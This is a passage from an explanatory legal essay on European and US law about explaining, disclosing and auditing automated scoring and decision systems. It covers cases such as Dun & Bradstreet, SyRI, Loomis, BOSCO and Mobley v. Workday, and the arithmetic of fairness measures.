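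Article 86(3) limits the article to cases where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that Article 86 therefore does not apply to credit scoring, since the credit directive covers the subject. That goes slightly too far, because the directive does not cover some loans, such as mortgages, and Article 86 might still add something where the GDPR's right does not apply because a human made the decision. Article 86 may also not cover the three-term formula, because the AI Act excludes software that merely executes rules written by people. If the lender's staff chose the numbers 4, 6 and 0.005 themselves, the formula is probably not an AI system. If they used a machine-learning method to derive the numbers from past loans, it may be one, although the applicant would see the same score. The GDPR and the credit directive do not distinguish between these cases.

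*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2017 warning by Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that even an accurate account of what drove a decision does little for someone who cannot challenge the result or get an error corrected. This concern applies to all three provisions. The credit directive comes closest to meeting it, because it combines the explanation with a right to request human intervention and a review of both the assessment and the decision. Article 86 gives the person an explanation but no right to a review.

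Bulgarian courts referred questions about Article 86 to the Court of Justice in two cases, *Yettel* (C-806/24) and *DZI* (C-245/25), the second named after a Bulgarian insurer. Both references reached the Court before Article 86 began to apply, which gave the Court a reason to treat questions about it as hypothetical. In *Yettel*, a telephone company was claiming unpaid charges from a customer, and the Sofia District Court asked what the customer could learn about the software that had calculated them. Annex III does not list billing software, so *Yettel* was also poorly suited to clarifying what the "main elements" of a decision are.

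## Secret systems and what courts can demand to see

*Dun & Bradstreet* entitles a refused applicant to an explanation of the procedure the lender "actually applied". But the applicant has no way of telling whether the lender has described that procedure or a more respectable one. Suppose the lender discloses its three-term formula, under which the applicant scored 51 against a pass mark of 60, while its software really calculates

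Score = 60 + 4 × years at address − 6 × missed payments + 0.005 × monthly income in euros − 10 for certain postcodes.

If the applicant lives in one of those postcodes, the software's score is 60 + 4 − 12 + 9 − 10 = 51, the same score the disclosed formula gives. Only someone with the same record who lives elsewhere could show that the explanation is false, because the disclosed formula gives that person 51 and the software gives 61. Testing an explanation therefore requires other people's results or the software itself, and the lender controls both.

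For this reason, the expert in CK's case had asked for other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court reasoned that without a check like this, any controller could give incorrect information and the right of access would be useless.

A list that can be used to test the explanation can also reveal the formula. The lender's disclosed formula contains four numbers, the starting 50 and three weights. Even if the lender had kept them secret, anyone with the data and scores of four sufficiently different applicants could find them by solving four equations. The list would also show the applicant how much strangers earn and which bills they missed.

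### The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet*

The Vienna court asked whether a controller could show such material only to a judge or regulator, an arrangement it called a "black box". The Court of Justice of the European Union largely adopted the idea. If a controller believes that the information it owes someone contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court. A claim of secrecy therefore moves the dispute to a body that can examine the material.

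The authority or court has to consider whether the information is a trade secret. Under the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets, information qualifies only if people in the trade do not generally know it or have ready access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The lender's exact weights might qualify, but the fact that it counts missed payments probably would not, since every lender does that.

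Even a genuine secret does not automatically justify withholding information. The authority or court must weigh the interests in the individual case, and under recital 63 of the GDPR the result should not be a refusal to provide all information. The Court of Justice took the method from *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, a 2023 judgment on personal data as evidence. In that case, the Court held that a national court may inspect the data itself, then disclose all or part of them to the other party if this goes no further than effective legal protection requires.

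What the applicant receives depends on that balance. A judge might release the points for the applicant's own data but not the full table of weights, or release the weights on condition that the applicant keeps them confidential. If the lender had concealed the postcode rule, the judge could order it to disclose only that rule.

Paragraph 4(6) of Austria's data protection law provided that, as a rule, people had no right of access where it would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR precludes this rule, because access and secrecy must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot definitively prescribe the result. A lender that spent years developing its model and one that bought a standard scorecard could both have invoked the Austrian rule, although secrecy matters much more to the first. Member states can still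 restrict access under Article 23 of the GDPR, but the restriction must be necessary and proportionate, respect the essence of the right, and include specific safeguards.

The judgment is less clear about when the lender must hand anything over. On a literal reading, the duty arises as soon as the lender believes a secret is involved. If one in twenty of the 200 people it refuses each day asked for an explanation, and it withheld something from each, it would have to send the authority ten files a day. A more practical reading is that the duty arises once an applicant complains or sues. The reference to a "competent" authority or court fits this reading, since no court is competent until someone brings a case.

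The Court also did not say what rights CK would have while a judge examined material she could not see. The Vienna court had asked this, and had also asked what she should receive if the version shown to the judge differed from the version sent to her. The Court of Justice merged these questions into a broader one and answered only that. CK's lawyer may therefore have to argue about a document that only the judge and Dun & Bradstreet have read. In lawsuits over misused trade secrets, the trade secrets directive allows courts to restrict documents to a small group, which must include at least one person from each party and that party's lawyer. National judges could do the same in access cases, although the directive does not require them to.

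### What the procedure demands of judges

Judges routinely weigh competing interests, but most cannot examine software, which is why the Vienna court had turned to an expert. Data protection authorities also need someone who can examine a model, but they are better placed than courts in some respects. The GDPR lets them obtain all the information they need for their tasks and binds their staff to professional secrecy.

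A judge who receives the lender's formula can easily redo the arithmetic but, as the postcode example shows, also needs to know that the lender's software used this formula on the day of the refusal. An expert could test the live system with invented applicants who differ in only one respect. Two test runs would reveal the postcode rule if the expert thought to vary the postcode.

Testing becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. A system with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. The expert could change one input at a time in 20 runs, but might miss a rule that applies only when two inputs occur together. Reading the code would show which combinations to try. A machine-learning model's code reveals less, because the results depend on numbers learned in training, so the expert needs those numbers too.

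Even a well-staffed court can only examine what the lender has kept. If the lender replaced its software after the refusal and saved no copy, nobody can test the version that scored the applicant.

### Judging a system unseen

Outside the GDPR, courts have had to rule on systems they could not examine. The Dutch government used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for benefit and tax fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the Information Bureau combined records from several public agencies, replaced names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. It then restored the identities of people who matched and sent their data to the social affairs ministry. The state kept the risk model, the comparison algorithm and the ministry's method of analysis secret. It refused to show them to parliament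 and told the judges no more than it had already published.

Several civil-society organisations and a trade union sued the state over SyRI, which they called an untargeted dragnet. The state said that the system only compared existing files. The legislation was compatible with either description. In *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), the Hague District Court did not need to choose between them, because Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the state to justify an interference with private life. The court held that the legislation was not transparent or verifiable enough for it to conclude that the interference was necessary and proportionate. It declined to rule on whether SyRI made automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

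The court did not require publication. According to the legal blog Rechtenadvies's (2020) paraphrase of the judgment, further legal safeguards might have made up for the lack of insight into the model. Regular inspection by an independent body would presumably have helped. The state had not even carried out a data protection impact assessment for each SyRI project.

The claimants stopped SyRI without learning how it worked. According to Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued, the government did not appeal. People the system had flagged learned little from the ruling, because the legislation had never required the authorities to tell them about a risk report and the judgment did not give them access to the model.

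In *State v. Loomis* (2016), secrecy did not stop the authorities from using COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, and the judge mentioned them when imposing a six-year prison term. The developer, Northpointe, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his constitutional right to due process because he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information.

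The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the claim. It reasoned that Loomis could check his own answers to the questionnaire and the public record of his offences, and that the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. It also forbade judges to treat such scores as the determining factor, and it required future reports to carry a warning that the developer had not disclosed how it calculates them. But checking the inputs would not have exposed the postcode rule in the lender's software, and it could not have exposed a similar flaw in COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked but got few answers.

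A federal court in Texas applied the same constitutional guarantee in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) and reached a different result. The school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program that estimates how much each teacher has contributed to pupils' test results, and used low ratings as a reason to end contracts. SAS, which makes the program, kept the equations and source code secret. The district did not verify the scores itself. It also would not correct one teacher's score in isolation, because each score depended on those of other teachers and a correction could change them all.

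The court found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right, and allowed their claim that the district had denied them fair procedure to continue. The district had asked to win without a trial, so the court did not decide whether the claim should ultimately succeed. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its code. He reasoned that if a public body's use of a secret algorithm breaches due process, the remedy is to stop using the algorithm, not to disclose it. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of unverified scores.

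### Access to the code

Italian teachers had a similar complaint about the software that assigned them to schools during a large recruitment drive in 2015. Some received posts far from home, in types of school that were not their first choice, while lower-ranked colleagues got better ones. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, treated the algorithm as an administrative rule expressed in mathematical form. Like any such rule, it had to be open to full review by a judge, and the people affected had to be able to find out who wrote it, how they developed it, which data it used and what priorities it followed. The court upheld the teachers' challenge because nobody could reconstruct why the software had made the assignments.

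That ruling established what the ministry must be able to explain, but it did not give any teacher the reason for a posting. An earlier case about teacher transfers had gone further on access. In March 2017, the Administrative Court of Lazio ordered the ministry to give a teachers' union the algorithm's source code. The ministry had offered a description of the algorithm and objected that the code was intellectual property.

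Spain's highest court had to decide whether a description was enough in a case about BOSCO. The program determines who qualifies for an electricity discount for vulnerable households. Electricity suppliers enter an applicant's details and see a green or red flag, which they have to follow. A red flag normally comes without reasons. Civio, a Spanish transparency foundation, asked the responsible ministry in 2018 for the technical specification, the test results and the source code. The national transparency council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code.

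Civio therefore had a functional description of BOSCO and a set of test cases. But a specification describes what the programmers were supposed to write, and they can make mistakes when they write it. Suppose the regulations grant the discount to households with an income of up to €15,000, and a programmer types "less than" instead of "no more than". The program would refuse every household that earns exactly €15,000, even though the specification was correct. Civio said it had already found errors, including wrongful refusals of widows, and wanted to look for others.

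Two courts ruled against Civio. They accepted technical reports warning that attackers could study the code for undiscovered flaws, reach data on disability or gender violence, and use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the National High Court held in April 2024 that Civio had not disproved these dangers, and noted that Civio could have offered its own expert evidence.

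Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) reversed that judgment on 11 September 2025 and ordered the state to provide the code. The transparency act allows limits on access only if they are justified and proportionate in the particular case, and the lower courts had not weighed the interests. The judges stressed that BOSCO decides automatically, gives no reasons and can repeat one mistake across thousands of applications. No independent authority checks such programs. A functional description was therefore not enough, because it did not let anyone verify in detail that the program followed the regulations.

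The Civio judgment and *Dun & Bradstreet* concern different needs, though they seem to conflict. *Dun & Bradstreet* held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, but in that case CK wanted to contest one result. Civio wanted to compare a program with published rules on behalf of everyone who might apply. The Spanish judges noted that the GDPR's duty to explain automated decisions differs from a duty to release source code, but does not exclude release.

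Civio may not have received the code yet, despite winning the case. In August 2026, its public record of the case, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, still listed the 2025 ruling as the latest event and did not mention Civio receiving the code.

### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

The Dutch government argued that fraudsters could use the details of SyRI to escape detection. The argument has some merit. One sample indicator was a sharp rise in a bank balance within a year, and someone who knows this can keep cash at home. However, the government had published that indicator itself. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the risk calculation worked. The danger of gaming is also a much stronger reason to withhold a model from the public than from judges, who could have examined it in confidence.

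The argument has even less force for a program like BOSCO, whose criteria are already in published regulations. For a lender, its force depends on the criterion. An applicant who knows the formula might start paying bills on time, which the lender wants, or might falsely claim to have lived at an address for three years longer than they have.

In BOSCO, the Tribunal Supremo had to accept the security risk as established because it could not review the lower courts' findings of fact. But it noted that the government's own experts had said disclosure creates this risk for any application. If that were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain a public body's source code. According to Civio (2025), the judges added that independent scrutiny can reveal flaws and lead to their correction. They cited Radar COVID, Spain's contact-tracing app, whose code the government had published.

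The court's first reply, that the government had described the danger only in general terms, is a stronger reason to release BOSCO than its second, that outside scrutiny improves security. Scrutiny improves security only if competent people study the code and report what they find. The court also suggested that the ministry could protect its intellectual property by having Civio sign a confidentiality agreement, in which case hardly anyone else would see the code.

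A private company's best reason for keeping its model secret is to protect its investment. The Tribunal Supremo gave this reason little weight because the state had created BOSCO for a public task and was not competing with anyone. Italy's Council of State went further in December 2019, in judgment 8472, holding that companies which supply software for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that comes with it. Neither court's reasoning applies to Dun & Bradstreet, which sells scores to private customers and has competitors who would want its formula. The Texas court's solution protects the investment in the code, but the developer can lose a customer as a result.

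### Wording or burden of proof

In each case, somebody lost because a fact remained unknown. The table includes both BOSCO appeals, which concerned the same request under the same statute.

| Case | Legal ground | What remained unknown | Who lost as a result | What the claimant could then check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis*, 2016 | Due process | How COMPAS weighed the factors | The defendant | His answers and criminal record |
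| *Houston*, 2017 | Due process | Whether the scores were right | The school district, at a preliminary stage | No code, but unverified scores could no longer lead to dismissal |
| Council of State, April 2019 | Transparency and judicial review of public decisions | Why the software made each posting | The ministry | Nothing from the ruling itself |
| SyRI, 2020 | Right to private life | What the risk model contained | The state | Nothing, but the system stopped |
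| BOSCO, National High Court, 2024 | Transparency act | How dangerous disclosure would be | Civio | The specification and test cases |
| BOSCO, Tribunal Supremo, 2025 | Transparency act | How dangerous disclosure would be | The ministry | The source code, once delivered |

*Loomis* and *Houston* were both due process cases, so the wording of the law does not explain why their outcomes differed. Loomis had to show that the information was inaccurate and that the judge had relied on it, which he could hardly do without seeing the weights. The Texas court instead asked whether teachers had a fair chance to find errors, so the secrecy supported their claim. The cases are not perfectly comparable, because the Wisconsin judges also believed that the scores had made no difference to the sentence.

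The BOSCO appeals come closer to a controlled comparison because both courts considered the same statute and technical reports. The National High Court expected Civio to disprove the danger, while the Tribunal Supremo expected the state to show why the danger outweighed the public interest. According to ESCR-Net's summary, *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*, the state also lost in SyRI partly because it had not proved that the system was transparent and verifiable.

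Legislators can influence who bears that burden. Spain's transparency act requires limits on access to be justified, and Article 8 of the Convention requires the state to justify its interference. But two courts ruled against Civio even though the Spanish act already contained that requirement.

The wording of the law has more influence on what the winner receives. Civio won access to the code because a transparency act gives access to documents. The SyRI claimants had the system stopped because the right to private life protects people from interference. Under the GDPR, CK gets an explanation, and a regulator or judge decides how much of the secret material she may see.

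*Dun & Bradstreet* first requires the company to hand over the material it wants to withhold. The judgment does not specify what happens if that material fails to show whether the explanation is true. A court could follow the Hague judges and count the doubt against the company. It could also follow the Wisconsin judges, which would leave the applicant with a correct list of personal data and an explanation the applicant can't check. A lender that has deleted the version of its software that scored the applicant can't know in advance which approach a court will take.

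## What courts and regulators mean by fairness

Suppose an expert finds the postcode rule in the lender's software, which takes 10 points from everyone in certain areas. An applicant from one of those areas could call the rule unfair because the lender kept quiet about it and few people would expect it, or because most people in those areas belong to an ethnic minority. The law treats these as separate complaints. Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR, which requires fair processing, governs how the lender used the applicant's data. Discrimination law compares how different groups fare, and it would still apply if the lender printed the rule on its application form.

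### Fair processing under the GDPR

The word "fairly" in Article 5(1)(a) has no exact counterpart in other language versions of the GDPR. The German text requires processing in good faith (*Treu und Glauben*), the French text loyalty (*loyauté*) and the Italian text *correttezza*, which can mean propriety or correctness. None of these terms obviously refers to equal results for different groups.

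In its 2020 guidelines on data protection by design, the European Data Protection Board described processing as unfair if it is "unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading". It also told controllers to respect people's reasonable expectations, avoid exploiting their vulnerabilities and check algorithms regularly for bias. The postcode rule could be unfair under this definition for both of the applicant's reasons, but a lender cannot tell from it how much detriment or surprise is too much.

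The Board has been more specific in binding decisions, which settle disputes between national authorities. Two decisions from December 2022 concerned Facebook and Instagram, whose owner, Meta, treated personalised advertising as part of its contract with users. The Irish authority proposed to penalise Meta for poor transparency but not for unfairness. After the Italian authority objected, the Board ruled that fairness is a separate requirement and that Meta had breached it too. It cited the unequal knowledge of Meta and its users, the take-it-or-leave-it terms and the lack of any way to opt out. Clearer wording would have solved only part of the problem, since a fully informed user would still have had to accept the advertising or leave.

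In August 2023 the Board applied the principle to two pop-up windows that TikTok showed to children. One invited new users to make their account private or to press "Skip", which left it public. The other showed "Post now" in bold, dark text beside a paler "Cancel", and a child who wanted to post privately had to cancel and then look for the settings. The Board found both designs unfair because they nudged children towards the public option. It told the Irish authority to order TikTok to remove them. The fines of €345 million in the same case were for other breaches. The finding did not depend on missing information, since a child could read every word on the buttons.

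In cases about scoring and data sharing, courts and regulators have mostly found unfairness where an organisation failed to inform people. In *Bara* (2015), under the directive that preceded the GDPR, the Court of Justice held that fair processing required a public body to tell people it was passing their data to another public body. Italy's data protection authority reasoned similarly when it fined two food delivery platforms in the summer of 2021, Foodinho €2.6 million and Deliveroo €2.5 million. Both companies scored their riders and used the results to decide who could book the best working hours. The authority treated an employer's duty to inform workers as an expression of *correttezza* (fairness), so the failure to explain the scoring breached both the transparency rules and the fairness principle.

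The authority also criticised the scoring itself, because neither company regularly checked whether its algorithms gave accurate results or took steps to reduce the risk of discriminatory effects. It particularly objected to Foodinho's use of customer feedback, since a customer who dislikes foreigners can lower a rider's score, and ordered the company to prevent such misuse. However, it tied the missing checks to the safeguards in Article 22(3) and the duty of data protection by design in Article 25, and did not find that any rider had received an unfairly low score. Each company received a single fine for about ten breaches, so nobody can tell how much of it was for unfairness. In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million for a similar mix of breaches.

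Mike cites Damian Clifford and Jef Ausloos's broader reading of fairness as a proportionate balance between individual rights and legitimate business interests. He adds that an opaque system by definition cannot demonstrate such a balance. His point holds for the lender's concealed postcode rule, because Article 5(2) requires the lender to be able to show that it complied, but it again makes fairness depend on transparency. If the lender published the rule with figures on defaults in each area, someone would still have to decide whether the balance was right. Under the TikTok decision, a company must not steer people towards the choice it prefers. None of these decisions establishes whether an openly disclosed postcode rule is fair.

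### Direct and indirect discrimination

The applicant would turn to discrimination law for that question. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes the two main prohibitions in Europe. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. Americans call these disparate treatment and disparate impact.

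A lender's postcode rule can be direct or indirect discrimination, depending on why the lender uses it. In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, where residents could not read them, and at 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court held that this was direct discrimination if the company had chosen the district for reasons connected with its residents' ethnicity. Otherwise, it could still be indirect discrimination. If the lender's software learned the postcode rule from past defaults and nobody thought about ethnicity, the applicant would probably have to argue indirect discrimination.

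The lender could then offer an objective justification, but it would have to show that the rule pursues a legitimate aim, such as avoiding bad loans, and is proportionate to it. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that whether this justification succeeds depends on all the circumstances, so people cannot always tell whether a practice is lawful. He also notes that a customer rejected by a bank's website cannot see whether the site rejects a disproportionate share of women.

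European law also does not fix how large a disadvantage must be. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice examined a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met that condition. The Court said this gap did not appear considerable, but that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted for a long time.

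American agencies use a numerical threshold, set out in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). They compare the share of applicants an employer selects from each racial, ethnic or sex group, and generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In *Seymour-Smith*, the proportion of women who met the condition was 89 per cent of the proportion of men, which would pass the four-fifths test.

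The guideline is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. If an employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but choosing one more woman and one fewer man would have made the rates equal. The guideline also compares only selection rates, so an employer that accepts 98 per cent of one group and 96 per cent of another easily passes, although it rejects the second group twice as often.

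A tool that fails the guideline can still be lawful. Under Title VII, the American statute on race and sex discrimination at work, the employer can show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can reply that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer equally well.

### Proof without statistics

A court can sometimes find indirect discrimination by examining how a score works. Deliveroo let its Italian riders book working sessions in three windows each Monday, at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. and 5 p.m., and riders with the best statistics chose first. A rider who missed a booked session, or cancelled it less than 24 hours beforehand, lost reliability points. Three trade unions argued that this penalised riders who went on strike.

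Deliveroo's system treated every late cancellation alike, whether the rider was on strike, ill or had simply changed plans. On 31 December 2020 the Bologna court agreed with the unions that this uniform treatment was discriminatory, because it put riders with a protected reason for their absence at a disadvantage. Italian law forbids discrimination at work because of personal beliefs, which the court took to include trade union beliefs. Deliveroo had made exceptions for riders recovering from an accident at work and for technical faults, so it could take the reason for an absence into account when it wanted to. The court awarded the unions €50,000, though Deliveroo had already stopped using the system.

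The unions did not need to count how many strikers had lost sessions, or to obtain the code. The test in European equality law is whether a rule *would* put a group at a particular disadvantage, and once the claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must disprove it. Following the ruling, a platform can check whether its score penalises conduct that the law protects. This is easy for a rule about cancellations but much harder for a model whose designers cannot list what it penalises.

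Zuiderveen Borgesius's study for the Council of Europe describes how a neutral definition can have a similar effect. An employer might define a good employee as one who is rarely late. That definition disadvantages people with an immigrant background if they tend to live further from work and depend on unreliable buses, even if they outperform their colleagues in other respects. A model that predicted punctuality perfectly could therefore still exclude them.

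The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which issues non-binding rulings on equal treatment, has handled cases in which people could see a system's effect without knowing its cause. Robin Pocornie, a Black student in Amsterdam, said that exam-monitoring software had repeatedly failed to detect her face until she shone a lamp on it. In December 2022 the institute found enough evidence to presume discrimination, relying partly on research showing that face detection often works less well for people with dark skin. It gave her university, the Vrije Universiteit, a chance to rebut the presumption. The university produced an analysis of log data, and in October 2023 the institute accepted that the software had not disadvantaged her because of her skin colour. It did find that the university had handled her complaint carelessly.

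In February 2025 the institute ruled against Meta over job advertisements. Facebook's algorithm had shown an advertisement for a receptionist almost entirely to women and one for a mechanic almost entirely to men, although the advertisers had not asked for this. The institute compared who saw the advertisements, not who was qualified for the jobs. An earlier case involved the dating app Breeze, which feared that its matching algorithm showed users with darker skin less often because they received fewer likes. Breeze asked the institute whether it could correct this, because it worried that a correction based on ethnicity might itself be discrimination. In September 2023 the institute told Breeze that it could. The three rulings are fairly consistent about who must explain a disparity, but they do not set a level at which a disparity becomes unlawful.

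### A duty to check for bias

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, even before anyone has proved a disadvantage. In *Bridges v South Wales Police*, the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges challenged the police's use of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. A lower court had rejected his equality argument because there was no firm evidence that the software was biased.

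On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that this was the wrong question. The duty concerns what an authority does to find out, and the police had never checked, directly or through an independent body, whether the software had an unacceptable bias on grounds of race or sex. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to reveal its training data. The judges found the refusal understandable, but it did not relieve the police of a duty they cannot delegate. An officer's review of each match before anyone approached the person did not satisfy the duty either, because checking individual matches cannot reveal a pattern across them.

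In one series of police deployments, the software produced 188 alerts for men, of which 124 (66 per cent) were false, and 102 for women, of which 84 (82 per cent) were false. The share of alerts that were false suggests a bias against women, but the chance of a scanned person triggering a false alert could suggest a bias against men. Nobody could calculate that chance, because the system deleted the images of people who did not match and so left no record of how many men and women it had scanned. If, hypothetically, it had scanned 62,000 men and 84,000 women, a man's chance of a false alert would have been 2 in 1,000 and a woman's 1 in 1,000.

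The Court of Appeal required the police to take reasonable steps to find out whether there was a disparity, but did not say which measure they should use or how much difference they could accept. This limited duty is practical to apply because both a police force and a judge can tell whether the force has commissioned a test. A force that tests carefully and finds a large disparity has done the investigation the Court required, but still has to decide what to do about the result. The duty binds only public bodies and private organisations exercising public functions, so it would not apply to the lender.

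### Mobley v. Workday

The largest pending case about hiring software is against a private vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and every employer rejected him. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some of the rejections allegedly arrived within hours.

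Rejections alone prove little about bias. According to the plaintiffs' figures, reported in BIN 1230, Workday's system received more than 356 million applications in 2024, and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications, so rejection is the normal result for everyone. Mobley has to show that the tools reduce a protected group's chances.

Workday does not employ the people its customers reject, so Judge Rita Lin first had to decide whether discrimination law covers it at all. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that she held a vendor can be liable as an "agent" of the employers that use its tools. She contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by age, whose maker would not be liable because the employer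 alone sets the criteria. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed the disparate impact claims to continue but rejected the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally.

In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) lists what they will have to prove: a significant disparate impact on a protected group, the specific practice at issue, and a causal link between the two. It does not list being qualified for the job, and it describes the injury as having to compete on unequal footing, which an applicant can suffer even if the employer would not have hired them.

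One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that the tool recommends nobody, so nobody could have been denied a recommendation. The judge said that a "low" rating could count as a denial, but left open whether "good" would, and told the parties to work out a definition. Their definition could considerably affect the statistics. If older applicants receive as many "low" ratings as younger ones but fewer "strong" ratings, the tool disadvantages them if every rating below "strong" counts as a denial, but not if only "low" does.

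Workday also objected that the group would mix qualified and unqualified applicants, which might make a disparate impact impossible to prove statistically. The judge accepted that this could be a problem for Mobley but left it for a later stage, because at that point she required only substantial allegations that the applicants were in a similar position.

In 2026 the rulings have mostly concerned who may sue and under which law. Workday argued that the federal age discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive reports that the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have taken that view. The judge rejected Workday's argument on 6 March, following what Bussing describes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* as decades of contrary decisions and regulatory practice. She dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim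 because the complaint did not explain how software could have detected her cancer and asthma.

The plaintiff rewrote the claim to allege that the tools can infer illness from indirect signs such as medical leave, and on 22 June the judge let it proceed. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that the judge did so because she had already given permission to repair that claim. The judge also allowed claims under California's own discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. She dismissed a new claim on behalf of Asian American applicants, which the plaintiffs had added without permission. Workday says the allegations are false and told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" (Reuters report carried by Claims Journal as *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*,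 2026). That would answer a claim of direct discrimination, but not one of disparate impact, which concerns criteria that look neutral.

Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reported on 7 July that the judge, in the latest procedural ruling, had refused to let Workday appeal the age question before the case ends. A vendor that sells across the United States therefore faces a claim in California that courts in Chicago or Atlanta would reject.

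The plaintiffs asked on 14 September for permission to proceed as a class action on race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings, which argue that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

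The missing analysis is a serious weakness at this stage because the age claim needs a measured effect. The comparison of employers is less persuasive, because people join such a lawsuit after employers reject them. Their declarations would mostly describe rejections even if the feature halved older applicants' chances. A useful comparison would include all applicants, successful or not, at both sets of employers. The hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027. After almost four years, no court has ruled on whether any Workday tool has a disparate impact.

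### One tool, four measures

The answer to the postponed question about qualified and unqualified applicants can decide a case. Suppose a hiring tool receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, with 500 qualified applicants in group A and 200 in group B. The tool produces these results.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
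| Shortlisted | 500 | 200 |
| Shortlisted and qualified | 400 | 160 |
| **Share of all applicants shortlisted** | 50% | 20% |
| **Share of qualified applicants shortlisted** | 80% | 80% |
| **Share of the shortlist that is qualified** | 80% | 80% |
| **Share of unqualified applicants shortlisted** | 20% | 5% |

Qualified applicants in both groups have the same chance of being shortlisted, and the same share of each shortlist is qualified. But group B's selection rate is 0.4 times group A's, far below the four-fifths threshold, and an unqualified member of group A is four times as likely to be shortlisted as an unqualified member of group B.

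Better engineering cannot remove the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people the tool shortlists and *v* the share of the shortlist that is qualified. The qualified people on the shortlist make up *pt* of the group, so the whole shortlist makes up

*s* = *pt* / *v*,

and the share of unqualified people who get onto it is

*f* = *pt*(1 − *v*) / [*v*(1 − *p*)].

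If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, *s* must differ too. So must *f*, unless the tool never shortlists an unqualified person. Even a perfect tool, which shortlists every qualified person and nobody else, would select 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, so it would fail the guideline by the same margin.

The employer could pass by shortlisting 400 people from group B, but only 200 people in that group are qualified, so at least half of the shortlist would be unqualified. It could instead cut group A's shortlist to 250. If 80 per cent of those were still qualified, the tool would shortlist only 200 of group A's 500 qualified applicants, or 40 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in group B.

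A dispute of this kind arose over COMPAS, the program used in Loomis's sentencing. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica reported that it predicted reoffending correctly 61 per cent of the time. As Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts, they found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labelled higher risk but not reoffend. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. The formulas show why both statements can be true.

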